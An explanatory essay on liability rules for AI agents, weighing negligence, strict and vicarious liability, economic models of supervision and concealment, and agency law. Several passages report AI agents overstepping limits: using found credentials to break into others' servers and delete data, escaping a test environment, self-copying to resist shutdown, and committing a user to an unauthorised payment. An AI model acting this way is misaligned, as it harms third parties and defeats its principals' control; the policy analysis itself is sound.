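# Liability of users and operators for their AI agents as an incentive to keep the agents traceable and under control

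## What the proposal says and the terms it uses

Liability rules for AI agents determine who pays when an agent causes harm. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks and takes actions in the world, such as sending messages, buying goods or running commands on a computer, with little human involvement. One common proposal would make the people who use or run agents pay. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) gives the two usual reasons for imposing liability: it compensates the people whom agents harm, and it makes those who build and run agents more cautious. A more specific version of the second reason is that people who must pay for the harm their agents do will keep those agents traceable to themselves and keep the means to stop them.

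### The parties

In an invented case, the owner of a bicycle parts shop with three employees installs an open-source agent on the office computer, gives it access to the shop's email, and has it update the price list every night from suppliers' catalogues. One night a supplier's site rejects the login. The agent searches the mailbox, finds a password that a web designer once sent by mistake, and uses it to enter a server that belongs to a dental practice in another town. It deletes a folder there to make room for its own files. The practice loses its appointment book and spends a week and several thousand dollars rebuilding it.

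Real agents have done things close to this. Li, in *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, describes OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own machine, reads email and executes commands. In April 2026 a coding agent at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses, ran into a credential problem. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, the agent found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume that held the company's production database. PocketOS was harmed by its own agent, whereas the dental practice has no contract with the shop and never had a chance to bargain for protection.

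The shop is the agent's principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts. The shop's owner is the user, the principal who gives the agent its task. The owner is also the operator, the person or business that sets up and runs the agent. If the owner had paid a contractor to install the agent and keep it running, the contractor would be the operator. The developer is the company that trained the underlying model, and it probably doesn't know about the shop. Many writers also use "deployer", a looser term for whoever puts an agent to work, usually the operator.

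One organisation can fill all these roles. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI system had escaped a testing ground and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a hub for AI software (Tucker 2026, *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*, Associated Press). OpenAI had trained the models, set them up and given them the task, so it would have been clear whom Hugging Face could sue. In the bicycle shop example, different parties fill the roles, as they do whenever a member of the public uses a company's model.

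The term "principal" comes from agency law, the rules about people who act for others. The standard American statement of those rules, which Kolt quotes, describes a relationship in which both sides consent to the agent acting on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control. Software does not obviously consent to anything, so the term is used for AI agents by analogy, and scholars disagree about how much of agency law should apply to them.

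### What a victim must prove

Suppose the dental practice sues the shop. What it has to prove depends on the liability rule.

Under negligence, people pay only if they failed to take the care a reasonable person would have taken in their position. The practice would have to show that the shop owner was careless in this way and that this caused the loss. It might point to the mailbox full of old passwords, or to a confirmation setting that the owner switched off. If the owner did everything a careful shopkeeper would do, the practice bears its own loss. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and security, describes negligence as the general default in American law. If the practice sued the developer instead, product liability, a stricter regime for makers of defective goods, would apply.

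Under strict liability, the practice would have to show that the agent belonged to the shop and deleted the folder, and the owner's precautions would be no defence. A similar rule applies to farmers whose animals stray and damage a neighbour's land. Keeper liability is the form of strict liability that makes whoever keeps a dangerous thing, such as a vehicle, liable for harm from its operation.

Vicarious liability makes one party pay for another's wrong because of the relationship between them, as an employer pays for an employee's. The practice would have to prove that the employee committed a wrong and did so within the scope of employment, meaning as part of the job rather than independently. Careful hiring and supervision do not excuse the employer. If a human clerk had broken into the server while updating prices, the main dispute would be whether the break-in was part of the job. With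 software, the practice would first have trouble proving that the program committed a wrong, because courts do not ordinarily regard a program as capable of committing one.

The choice of liability rule strongly affects incentives. Hawthorne points out in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* that reasonable care may not eliminate the risk agents pose to third parties. If so, under a negligence rule third parties bear any harm that careful principals fail to prevent, and those principals have no financial reason to reduce it.

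### What it means for an agent to be tethered

An agent is attributable if others can trace its actions to an identified principal. It is controllable if that principal can monitor it, restrict it and shut it down. An agent with both properties is tethered.

The term "untethered" comes from *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*, an August 2026 essay by the economist Tyler Cowen and Sonia Farrell Pearson of Harvard. They call an agent untethered when there is no "meaningful or actionable way" to connect its actions to a legally accountable person or institution. This definition covers only traceability. Broughel's reply, *Operation Chokepoint for AI Agents*, quotes it but takes it to mean an agent that nobody controls. Traceability and control are separate properties, and liability affects each differently, but they are easy to confuse because an agent that has slipped away from its owner has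 often lost both.

An agent can be traceable and still impossible to stop. Cowen and Pearson mention platforms on which people can create agents that have no activity logs or off switch, hold cryptocurrency, and copy themselves when someone tries to shut them down. If the bicycle shop's owner launched such an agent under his own name, the dental practice would know whom to sue. It might win, but the agent would keep running, and no amount of damages would enable the owner to stop it. For agents of this kind, the threat of paying damages can only work before launch.

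The opposite case is a swindler who runs an agent on his own hardware under a false identity. He can switch it off at any time, and no victim can find out who he is. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine investigators whose only lead is a log entry from something that identifies itself as a particular build of Claude, Anthropic's model. The label reveals little about who sent it. The three authors compare the trick to credit card fraud, but think starting another copy of a model is vastly easier than stealing a human identity.

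Cowen and Pearson also count an agent as untethered if its owner is a shell company that is on the public register but has no assets. It seems better to keep that case separate, because such an agent may be both attributable and controllable. The problem is that its owner is judgment-proof, meaning too poor or too well shielded to pay the damages a court would award. Registering agents would help with the swindler but not with the shell company, whose name is already on the register.

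### The incentive claim, step by step

The claim that liability keeps agents tethered is a chain of four steps:

1. When an agent does harm, the victim can trace the harm to a principal.
2. That principal pays.
3. Principals therefore expect to pay if their agents do harm.
4. Principals who expect to pay supervise their agents and keep them identifiable.

Each step takes something for granted.

An agent's actions can be traced only if they leave a trail that someone can follow. The dental practice would see a login with a valid password from an unfamiliar internet address, and would need help from service providers to trace it further. Tracing is harder when agents recruit other agents. Arbel and colleagues describe a household assistant that makes seventeen copies of itself to speed up a home network and consults models from several other companies. When the FBI arrives three months later,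 some of the agents involved no longer exist. Werbach argues in *Agents, Inc* that law needs certain preconditions to function, including identifying the responsible actor and tracing causation, and that these are missing when agents act. Shruti Rajagopalan of the Mercatus Center writes, in an abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), that for two thousand years nonhuman legal persons such as corporations have operated through human officeholders whom the law can find and question, but that an AI agent sometimes has no such human.

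Payment depends on some rule making this principal liable and on the principal having the money. Arbel and colleagues note that principals may be abroad, dead, hard to find or without assets a court could seize. The bicycle shop can pay for harm to an appointment book but not to a hospital's records. Cowen and Pearson cite the economist Steven Shavell, who formalised decades ago the point that liability deters people only up to the value of what a court can seize. They add that threatening a ten-year-old with a bill for $10 million may work no better than threatening one for $10,000.

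The expectation of liability works as an incentive only if principals know the rule and believe that someone will enforce it against them. At present they have little basis for either. AFP's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* (2026) called responsibility for an AI that acts on its own an untested legal question. Seven weeks later, Tucker still found the prospects of accountability unclear for the break-ins by the AI companies' own models, even though the defendants in those cases are rich and famous. A shopkeeper has less reason to expect to be held liable. Cowen and Pearson point out that thousands of people have set up OpenClaw agents in the same way, and ask whether luck alone should determine which of them is liable. People who think liability will fall on very few of them, by chance, may not change their behaviour much.

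The supervision part of the claim depends on the strongest assumptions. One is that the principal can supervise the agent usefully. Kolt observes that agents working at superhuman speed and scale will be expensive to monitor, and that close human oversight defeats the purpose of having them. If checking the agent's work takes as long as doing it, a principal who faces liability would sensibly use the agent less. That also reduces harm, but not through the supervision the claim describes.

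The other assumption, that people who expect to be held liable will want to stay identifiable, looks like the weakest step in the argument. Arbel and colleagues argue that everyone who makes or uses AI agents runs some risk of liability and knows it, so everyone prefers, other things equal, that their agents' actions be hard to trace back to them. Liability therefore gives the shop owner a reason to hide as well as a reason to supervise, and hiding may cost less than supervising.

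Something else has to discourage anonymity. The people an agent deals with could do so. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) points out that training an agent to behave well does not assure the other side of a transaction that any human will answer for it. Counterparties who want that assurance can insist on knowing who is behind the agent. Broughel describes a legal version of this pressure, in which providers of computing power and payment services are liable if they serve unregistered agents. Such agents would struggle to get these services, much as a ship without a flag struggles to dock. Either arrangement would affect agents that need to buy something from law-abiding firms. But the dental practice never agreed to deal with the agent, so it could not have asked for identification.

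Under ordinary agency law, whether people are liable for what their agents do depends partly on how much control they exercise over them. Kolt quotes a warning that operators of AI programs could therefore avoid liability by failing to control them. Strict liability closes this gap because the victim does not have to prove control, but it does not reduce the incentive to avoid being traced.

### Who should pay

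Those who agree that some human should pay still disagree about which one.

In *AI and Liability*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2026) argues that whoever deploys an AI agent should be liable for what it does, on the same terms as for human staff. A company that hires writers is liable for their errors, and a company whose representative signs a contract must honour it. Schneier sees no reason for this to change when software does the job. His argument is partly about incentives. If businesses could blame faulty AI, they would have a reason unrelated to quality to replace people with it, because the AI would be cheaper and would also absolve them of every mistake.

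He draws on two rulings. In one, Air Canada's chatbot promised a customer a discount that the airline later refused. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, but the customer won. In the other, a German court in June 2026 held Google liable for its AI search summaries and rejected the defence that users can check for themselves.

This parity between people and software is hard to fault. But in both rulings the company had addressed the public through its own website, so nobody had to trace anything, and both defendants could pay. The law firm Jones Walker notes that the Air Canada decision came from a Canadian administrative tribunal in a simple consumer dispute and does not bind American courts. Parity would also limit the deployer's liability, because employers are not liable for everything their employees do. Arbel and colleagues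 give the example of a Wal-Mart worker who goes on a murderous rampage for personal reasons. Even if the bicycle shop's agent is treated like a human clerk, it remains open whether breaking into a server was part of the job.

Lior (2020), in *AI Entities as AI Agents*, developed the analogy with employment at length before today's agents existed. The forum post *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, written after the Hugging Face break-in, goes well beyond the analogy. It proposes that anyone who deploys a model be liable for its acts as if they were the deployer's own, under criminal as well as civil law. A commenter objected that the owner of a dog that bites someone should pay the medical bills, but that it would be deranged to treat the owner as having bitten the victim on purpose.

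Others would rely on existing negligence law. A proposal from the Institute for Law & AI would make it easier for victims to establish that a defendant owed them a duty of care, but courts would still examine closely whether the defendant was careless and whether the harm was foreseeable. Jack Nelson, a security executive and lawyer at the software company Ivanti, explained the underlying idea to Tucker with the example of a tiger's owner, who is responsible for not having put a lock on the cage.

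A third group favors holding developers liable. The think tank interface cites Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, which moves liability from the person in the car to the manufacturer or software developer once the vehicle reaches a certain level of autonomy. By the same reasoning, the less the bicycle shop's owner has to do with the agent's choices, the stronger the case for holding the company that trained it liable.

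Arbel and colleagues would make the agent itself liable too, by having it act through a company that humans own and AI systems run. They accept that human principals should often be liable, but doubt that principals can foresee or prevent enough of what capable agents will do.

### The kinds of evidence

Almost none of the evidence on the incentive claim comes from AI agents. No legal system has made principals pay for their agents' harm often enough to show whether this changes how principals behave. Economic models give precise predictions of how people respond to liability, under stated assumptions. Agency law, tort law, and the new statutes and bills set out who would legally have to pay. The closest thing to a field test is the century in which vehicle owners have paid for harm done with their cars. Studies of hazardous industries help show whether liable parties can pay, since many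 firms there could not cover the damage they caused. Laboratory experiments show how people behave when they delegate a task and may be held responsible for the result. Surveys of the agents now in use address tracing directly and are the only large body of evidence about the technology itself. The rest of the evidence requires an inference from drivers, industrial firms or experimental subjects to people such as a bicycle shop owner whose agent handles email.

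## What economic models predict

Economists began to model liability for accidents in the early 1970s, and the basic model fits in a few lines. Someone, whom the literature calls the injurer, does something that might harm a stranger. The injurer spends an amount x on care. The chance of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises, and each extra dollar of care lowers it by less than the dollar before. An accident causes harm worth L. The best level of care for society is the one that minimises

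x + p(x)L,

the cost of care plus the expected harm. A liability rule does its job if injurers choose that level for their own selfish reasons. The formula in this form comes from a survey of the field, Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*.

For an AI agent, care mostly means supervision. Suppose a company runs an agent that, if unsupervised, has a 2% chance each year of doing $1,000,000 of damage to a hospital's records. Checking the agent's logs, restricting its permissions and approving its riskier actions reduces the chance to 0.5% and costs $6,000 a year. With these invented numbers, the expected harm is $20,000 a year without supervision and $5,000 with it. Supervision therefore prevents $15,000 of expected harm a year, which leaves society $9,000 better off after subtracting its cost.

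### Care and the amount of activity

Under strict liability the company pays for all the harm its agent does, so its expected costs are the same as society's, $11,000 a year with supervision and $20,000 without, and it supervises. Under negligence, if courts treat supervision as reasonable care, a company that supervises spends $6,000 a year and owes nothing, while one that doesn't can expect to pay $20,000 a year in damages, so the company again supervises. Shavell credits Brown with proving in 1973 that the two rules lead to the same care, provided courts set the standard correctly.

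A court needs a lot of information to set the standard of care for negligence correctly. Under strict liability it has to establish only the harm, but under negligence it also has to work out how much care would have been best and how much the company took. The standard cannot include precautions that the court is unable to observe. Shavell's example is how often a driver glances at the rear-view mirror. With AI agents, it might be whether the employee who approves an agent's actions reads them first. A court can find out that someone clicked "approve" a hundred times, but probably not how often that person was paying attention. This matters less under strict liability, because a company whose staff approve actions unread pays for any harm that results.

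Strict liability and negligence differ in how much of a risky activity they lead people to undertake. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, uses drivers as an example. Under negligence, a driver who takes due care owes pedestrians nothing, so he will make even trips he barely values, although every extra mile puts somebody at risk. Under strict liability, he drives only when the trip is worth more to him than the harm he can expect to pay for.

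Suppose the company's agent is worth $8,000 a year to it. Under strict liability the agent would cost the company $11,000 a year even with the best supervision, so the company stops using it. Under negligence the company spends $6,000 on supervision and keeps a profit of $2,000, while strangers bear $5,000 a year of expected harm. Society loses $3,000 a year even though the company supervises the agent carefully. A court could in theory declare it negligent to run the agent at all, but it would have to know what the agent was worth to the company, and courts seldom examine that in negligence cases.

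The level of activity probably matters more for agents than for cars, since a principal can start fifty copies of an agent almost as easily as one. Under negligence, fifty well-supervised agents of this kind would leave strangers with $250,000 of expected harm a year. That harm is a reason to use strict liability, but American courts generally reserve it for activities that are both dangerous and uncommon. Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, argues that courts are wrong to require that the activity be uncommon. If they keep this requirement, they will have less room to apply strict liability to agents as more people use them.

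Victims can take care too. The dental practice whose server the bicycle shop's agent entered could have changed its password. If strict liability compensated victims whatever they did, they would have no reason to take care, so the usual version denies damages to careless victims. Shavell proved that even then, no rule based only on care and harm can lead both injurers and victims to choose the right level of activity, because each side would have to bear the whole loss to do so. He would choose strict liability where limiting injurers' activity matters more than limiting victims' activity. That seems clearly true of agents that break into strangers' servers, since it would be undesirable for hospitals to keep fewer records to avoid break-ins.

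### Paying for what someone else does

In the basic model, the injurer causes the harm in person. Sykes, in *The Economics of Vicarious Liability* (1984), studied firms whose human agents cause the harm. The paper compares personal liability, where only the agent pays, with vicarious liability, where the victim can collect from the agent or the principal.

If an agent can pay any judgment in full, and the agent and its firm can contract at little cost over who bears the liability, it hardly matters which of them the law holds liable, because they can reallocate the cost between themselves. The choice matters when the agent can't pay. If only the agent is liable, the firm then escapes part of the cost of its accidents. Its agents take too little care, and the firm grows too large because its prices leave out some of the harm.

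Sykes found that vicarious liability makes agents who couldn't pay for an accident take proper care if the principal can cheaply observe how careful they are. The principal gives orders, pays the agents who follow them and dismisses those who don't. If the principal can't observe care, it can only reward or punish results, and further punishment doesn't deter an agent who would already lose everything after an accident. Vicarious liability could then even reduce care slightly, because it makes agents less valuable to hire, so their pay may fall, leaving them with less to lose. Sykes thought this effect was small and expected the rule to still do good by shrinking risky businesses to their proper size. He also expected some principals to switch to agents with more money.

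An AI agent ordinarily owns nothing that a court could seize, so it is an extreme case of the penniless agent, and the case for making the principal pay is correspondingly strong. But most of the tools in Sykes's model don't work on software, because a principal cannot dock its pay. The principal can only choose a safer product, restrict it, supervise it, or do without it. The outcome therefore depends heavily on the cost of supervision. In the example, supervision lowers expected harm by $15,000 a year, so the company will supervise at any price up to that. If agents work so fast that proper supervision costs $16,000, the company will not supervise them, even though it is liable. It will either pay out $20,000 a year on average or give up the agent.

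Using liability to keep agents under control may be expensive. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025), an informal principal-agent analysis, lists ways that supervision of language models fails, including deception and a tendency to give evaluators the answers they would like. Gabison and Xian also doubt that users can avoid accidents most cheaply, since a user may be unable to recognize or fix a dangerous defect in an agent. Providers cannot foresee what users will do with their agents and are reluctant to accept a risk they can't measure. Gabison and Xian would let users and providers divide the risk by contract, once lawmakers have settled who is liable by default.

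*Vicarious Liability and the Intensity Principle* adds that vicarious liability need not lead to efficient care if the principal is itself short of money, or if agents can extract extra pay because the principal knows less than they do. The first problem remains with software agents, but the second largely disappears because software doesn't bargain over wages.

### Principals who cannot pay

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) formally models what happens when an injurer's assets are smaller than the harm. In one example, an electric utility builds a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses because the utility has only $100 million to lose.

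If the company's assets, A, are less than $1,000,000, an unsupervised agent costs it 2% of A a year in expected damages, and a supervised one costs $6,000 plus 0.5% of A. Supervision therefore saves 1.5% of A in expected damages, which covers its $6,000 cost only if A is at least $400,000. If the bicycle shop, with $100,000 in assets, ran the same agent, it would expect to pay $2,000 a year without supervision and $6,500 with it. The shop won't supervise the agent, but will keep running it if it is worth $8,000 a year. The expected harm to others stays at $20,000 a year.

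Strict liability can therefore leave agents with users who can't pay for the harm the agents cause. A company that could pay gives up the $8,000 agent, while the shop that can't pay keeps using it without monitoring it. Kolt worries about a similar effect among developers. If the law held agents built for a specialised field to a higher standard, OpenAI and Google might decline to build them and leave the work to poorer companies whose agents would be less reliable.

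Negligence works slightly better than strict liability when principals have few assets. A company that supervises owes nothing under negligence, so it supervises once 2% of its assets covers the $6,000 cost of supervision, which happens at $300,000. Companies with assets between $300,000 and $400,000 therefore supervise under negligence but not under strict liability. Shavell proved the general version of this result.

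Others have disputed how generally negligence leads to more care than strict liability. Shavell assumed that care takes effort, not money. If care costs money, injurers who spend on it have less left for victims to collect, and *On the Judgment Proof Problem* reports that strict liability then leads to more care. This objection is relevant because supervising an agent costs money, but in the example it only lowers the threshold under strict liability from $400,000 to $398,000 and leaves the one under negligence at $300,000. *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers*, by Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, also rejects the claim that negligence is generally better, and finds that it can leave society worse off, equally well off or better off than strict liability.

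Even rich principals can fall below the $400,000 threshold if several parties share liability. Suppose a strict liability rule splits the $1,000,000 equally among the user, the operator and the developer. Each then has only $333,333 at stake, so the company that could supervise the agent for $6,000 no longer has enough reason to do so. Shavell notes that a negligence rule avoids this problem when injurers act separately, because a party who is careless while the others are careful faces the entire loss alone. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies his reasoning to the chain of companies behind an agent and warns that any party not exposed to liability will invest too little in prevention. In its example, the human who approves an agent's last step can be liable for it, while the designer of the faulty memory system that caused the error is not.

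### Principals who can hide

A victim also has to find out whose agent did the harm. Let q be the chance that this happens. The company's expected damages are then the chance of an accident, times q, times whichever is smaller, its assets or the harm. Supervision pays only if

q × (the smaller of A and L) ≥ $400,000.

A company with $5 million in assets and a 30% chance of being traced has the equivalent of $300,000 at stake and won't supervise.

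Even if nobody tries to hide, q can be low. Victims rarely sue when the suit would cost more than the harm, and Shavell cites estimates that running the legal system costs a dollar or more for every dollar that victims receive. The dental practice's loss of several thousand dollars might not be worth a lawyer's time. Courts also usually require proof that the defendant more likely than not caused the harm, so if three shops' agents were in the server that night and nobody can tell which one deleted the folder, all three may escape liability. Some courts have instead made each defendant pay in proportion to the probability that it was responsible. In Shavell's model this restores the incentive, provided the courts can estimate the probabilities.

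Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan argue that being hard to find and being poor, which earlier writers had grouped together, affect behaviour differently. The bicycle shop's $100,000 covers any small accident in full, so the shop still has the right incentive to prevent small accidents, but a shop that victims trace only one time in ten has a tenth of the right incentive for accidents of every size.

So far q has been fixed, but principals can change it, for instance by paying for an agent's hosting through someone else's account. Suppose the company can cut q from 1 to 0.1 for $500 a year, and has enough money to pay in full if caught. The company now has four options.

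| Option | Supervision | Hiding | Expected damages | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiable, supervised | $6,000 | $0 | $5,000 | $11,000 |
| Identifiable, unsupervised | $0 | $0 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Hidden, supervised | $6,000 | $500 | $500 | $7,000 |
| Hidden, unsupervised | $0 | $500 | $2,000 | $2,500 |

The cheapest option is to hide and not supervise. Under the same liability that led the company to supervise its agent when it could not hide, it now runs an untraceable agent without supervision. The company will stay identifiable only if being untraceable becomes over $8,500 a year more expensive. Hiding can also make it worthwhile to run agents that an identifiable company would give up under strict liability. For example, a hidden company earns $5,500 a year from such an agent worth $8,000 a year.

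This puts a price on the preference for untraceable agents that Arbel and colleagues attribute to everyone who makes or uses them. They add that people can obscure who is responsible by using more agents, much as they set up subsidiaries of subsidiaries.

The preference holds only if other things are equal, and often they are not. Hiding may cost far more than $500 for an established company, which has customers, auditors and employees who talk. Hiding may also be less effective for such a company. In the example, hiding pays if it lowers the chance of being traced below 90%, because the saving in damages then exceeds $500. If the chance stays above 40%, the company that hides still supervises its agent, so the agent is controllable but not attributable. The company stops supervising too only if the chance falls below 40%.

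The liability rule also makes a difference here. Under negligence, an identifiable company that supervises pays $6,000 and no damages, so hiding and not supervising saves it $3,500, compared with $8,500 under strict liability. Hiding while still supervising saves it nothing. Strict liability controls the number of agents better, but it gives careful principals more reason to hide because they must pay for accidents they couldn't prevent. A driver who hits someone and considers leaving the scene faces the same calculation. These figures leave out the costs a careful principal might face in a lawsuit even if it won, which would make hiding more attractive under negligence too.

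### Testing the remedies

The textbook remedy when some injurers escape liability is to raise the damages for those who are caught. If courts catch injurers with probability q, damages of L/q restore an expected payment equal to the harm L. With q at 0.1, a hidden company would owe $10,000,000 if caught after a $1,000,000 accident. Hiding without supervision would then cost $20,500 a year, hiding with supervision $11,500, and staying identifiable with supervision $11,000. The company would therefore stay identifiable, but doing so saves it only the $500 that hiding costs.

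The multiplier has to apply only to principals who hid. Shavell would apply punitive damages to a firm that dumps toxic waste at night but not to one that causes harm in plain view. If courts instead multiplied everyone's damages by ten because agents in general are hard to trace, an identifiable company that supervised its agents would pay $56,000 a year and a hidden one $11,500, which would drive careful companies to hide. Courts therefore have to judge, case by case, whether a principal hid and how well.

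The company must also have the money to pay damages. With damages of $10 million, staying identifiable is its cheapest choice only if it has at least $9 million in assets. Between $4 million and $9 million, it hides but still supervises the agent. Below $4 million, it hides and doesn't supervise, even if it has enough to pay for the hospital's records three times over. Larger damages awards can offset a low q only as long as the company has the assets to pay them.

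A penalty for concealment can be much smaller if it doesn't depend on an accident. If an authority found one hidden agent in ten each year, a fine of a little over $85,000 would cancel the $8,500 advantage of hiding. A penalty imposed only after an accident has to be in the millions, because a hidden company is caught only if its agent does harm and someone traces it, which in the example happens once in five hundred years. How often an authority could find hidden agents depends on the identity schemes that governments and companies build for them. Businesses could also discourage concealment by refusing to deal with anonymous agents. An agent worth $30,000 a year would have to lose more than a quarter of that value before its owner chose to be identifiable.

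A fine for hiding would make the bicycle shop identifiable, but the shop would still not supervise its agent. With $100,000 in assets, it saves only $1,300 a year by hiding, so a fine of about $13,000 would be enough to deter it at the same rate of detection. Shavell's 1986 article mentions criminal liability for people in this position, because the threat of prison deters those who have nothing else to lose. He adds that such punishment is expensive for society.

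Courts could penalise keeping no records, a milder form of concealment. *Acting with AI* (2026), which proposes a way to divide fault between people and AI systems, argues that missing evidence is not neutral when the developer or deployer controlled the logging. If courts presumed that a company without logs had not supervised its agents, a careful company that kept none would be liable even for accidents that happened despite its care. In the example, logs would therefore be worth $5,000 a year to it. Such a presumption gives companies a reason to keep records, but only if victims can identify them.

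With insurance, liability can give an incentive even to principals who have too little money to pay damages themselves. These principals seldom buy it voluntarily, because most of the premium would cover losses they would never have had to pay. Without insurance, the bicycle shop expects to pay $2,000 a year in damages, while full cover plus supervision would cost it $11,000. The law therefore has to require insurance. Shavell showed that whether compulsory cover works well depends on how well insurers can observe the care that policyholders take.

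If the insurer can tell whether the agent is supervised, it charges $5,000 for a supervised agent and $20,000 for an unsupervised one. Any owner that can afford the premium then supervises, even one with few assets. If the insurer can't tell, the premium is the same either way, and the owner saves the $6,000 cost of supervision by not supervising. Nobody supervises, and insurers end up charging everyone $20,000. Compulsory cover then makes a company with $500,000 in assets more careless, because it would have supervised without insurance. Even so, the insurance ensures that the hospital is paid, and it leads owners to give up agents that aren't worth $20,000 a year to them.

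Agents may suit insurers better than many older risks, since their actions can leave detailed records. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) tries to use such records to price insurance, by linking the loss figures that a contract needs to the agent's observable behaviour, the setting in which a customer uses it, and the customer's exposure. If this works, insurers could observe supervision that courts can't. But if an insurer sees only whether a company has a supervision policy, and not whether anyone follows it, it can't base premiums on actual supervision, and the insurance can weaken the company's incentive to supervise.

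Compulsory insurance also makes hiding more attractive to those with few assets. Before the requirement, the bicycle shop could save $1,300 a year by hiding. Once it has to pay for cover and supervision, it can save $10,300. Someone would therefore need to check for insurance before an agent could operate, as some hosts or payment firms might. Requiring minimum assets is simpler, but Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, points out that it shuts out people who ought to take part. A rule that only firms with $1,000,000 may run such agents would exclude a shop whose agent was worth $15,000 a year, even though the agent costs society only $11,000.

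### Models written for AI agents

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) applies a formal model of this kind to AI agents. Each deployer chooses how much effort to put into verifying what its agents do, and bears only a fraction ϑ, between 0 and 1, of the harm that verification fails to prevent. The deployers are alike, and each takes the others' efforts as given. Verification also produces precedents, tools and safety knowledge that every other deployer can use, a benefit the accident model leaves out. Each deployer bears the full cost of its effort but receives only a small part of the gain, so all of them verify too little. As ϑ approaches 0, so does verification effort, and the volume of unchecked work rises. The model's ideal planner would set ϑ to 1.

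In the example, ϑ is q × min(A, L) / L, and supervision stops when ϑ falls below 0.4. The model attributes a low ϑ to weak liability rules, lax enforcement and harms that are spread out or slow to appear. A company that can lower its own ϑ by spending $500 is a harder problem, because a legislature that sets full liability in law may get very little of it in practice. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* is more hopeful about markets. It expects firms to compete by selling results with a guarantee, which would favour those with enough capital to absorb the losses when an agent fails.

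*Delegation Rights* (2026) models a different question, how rights over delegation to agents affect investment, and derives no unique liability rule. It suggests that responsibility should fall on whoever is best placed to prevent, monitor or control a risk. Users would then be responsible for less than the incentive claim implies. The agent's provider would answer for acts outside the agent's authority, missing logs and failure to respect a withdrawal of permission, while the account holder would answer mainly for deliberate misuse, fraudulent instructions and knowingly overriding warnings. This division assumes a system of certified agents in which authorisations and logs exist. The paper would also let regulators require providers of high-risk agents to insure themselves or post a bond.

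*The Agent Economy* (2026) predicts, without using an economic model, that a person who bears full liability for an agent they create or run (its sponsor) will keep tight control of it to limit their exposure. The paper treats this as a drawback because its goal is more autonomy for agents. It recommends starting with sponsor liability and moving gradually to insurance and stakes, meaning money put up in advance that can go towards damages.

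Stakes have an advantage that *The Agent Economy* does not state explicitly. If an agent's owner forfeits a deposit whenever the agent does harm, nobody has to find the owner or hope that the owner is solvent. Someone still has to establish that this agent did the harm. In the example, a deposit of $400,000 would be enough to make even an anonymous owner supervise the agent. But the bicycle shop doesn't have $400,000, so requiring a deposit that large would keep it from using the agent.

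## What agency law and negligence already make principals pay for

Economic models treat the liability rule as a legislature's choice, but common-law courts already have rules for people who act through others, and they apply them unless a statute overrides them. An employer pays for many of its employees' wrongs even if it was careful, while someone who uses a tool generally pays only for using it carelessly. What the bicycle shop owes the dental practice therefore depends partly on whether a court compares the shop's agent to a clerk or to a tool.

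### How a principal answers for a human agent

American courts often follow the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of the case law published in 2006 by the American Law Institute, an association of judges, lawyers and professors. It is not a statute, so courts can depart from it.

A principal is responsible for what an agent does with actual authority. Under § 2.02, agents have actual authority to do whatever they reasonably believe the principal wants, given what the principal has told them. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) gives the example of a boss who hands an assistant a document, says it must reach an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning, and picks up the phone. The assistant sends it by a $150 courier, although the post office would have charged $75. The boss has to pay the $150 because the assistant could reasonably think that such an urgent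 instruction covered it.

Apparent authority, in § 2.03, depends on what the principal's words or conduct lead an outsider to reasonably believe. A shop that puts a man behind its counter cannot undo a sale by proving it had privately told him not to sell. This rule could matter when AI agents negotiate. *Acting with AI* retells a New York Times report from March 2026 about a man who asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed that he would pay 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000) for a corporate sponsorship. He had probably not authorised this, so to enforce the deal the organisers would have needed to show that his own conduct made it reasonable to believe he had. They threatened to bar him from the event, and he paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

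Both kinds of authority matter mostly for deals. For accidents and other wrongs, the main rule is the scope of employment, in §§ 2.04 and 7.07. An employer is liable for wrongs that employees commit while doing assigned work, or anything else under the employer's control, even if the employer had forbidden the act. The exception, in § 7.07, is an independent course of conduct, which employees pursue for their own reasons and not for the employer's benefit. Courts call a small deviation from the job a detour and a complete departure from it a frolic. The employer is liable if a delivery driver hits a cyclist on a short detour for coffee, but generally not if the driver has borrowed the van to go to a wedding in another state.

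An employee who uses a forbidden method to do the job is not on a frolic. A human clerk who used a stranger's password to finish the bicycle shop's price list would be breaking the law, but for the shop's benefit, so the shop would probably be liable. Lior notes that employers are generally not liable for an employee's deliberate wrongs unless the employee commits them out of a desire to serve the employer.

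The scope rule covers only employees, whose employer has the right to control how they work. A client who hires an independent contractor, such as a builder, and specifies only the result is generally not liable for the contractor's wrongs. But under § 7.03 any principal is liable for its own negligence in selecting, supervising or controlling an agent. If a firm gave its van to a driver without checking his record, which included drunk driving, it might have to pay for a crash even if he was on a personal trip to the wedding.

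### Whether software can be an agent

The Restatement's comments exclude software from being an agent. An agent has to be a person, meaning someone who can hold legal rights and owe legal duties, and comment e to § 1.04(5) rules out inanimate objects and animals. Under comment b to § 3.05, a child who buys things online with a parent's permission can be the parent's agent, but the computer cannot.

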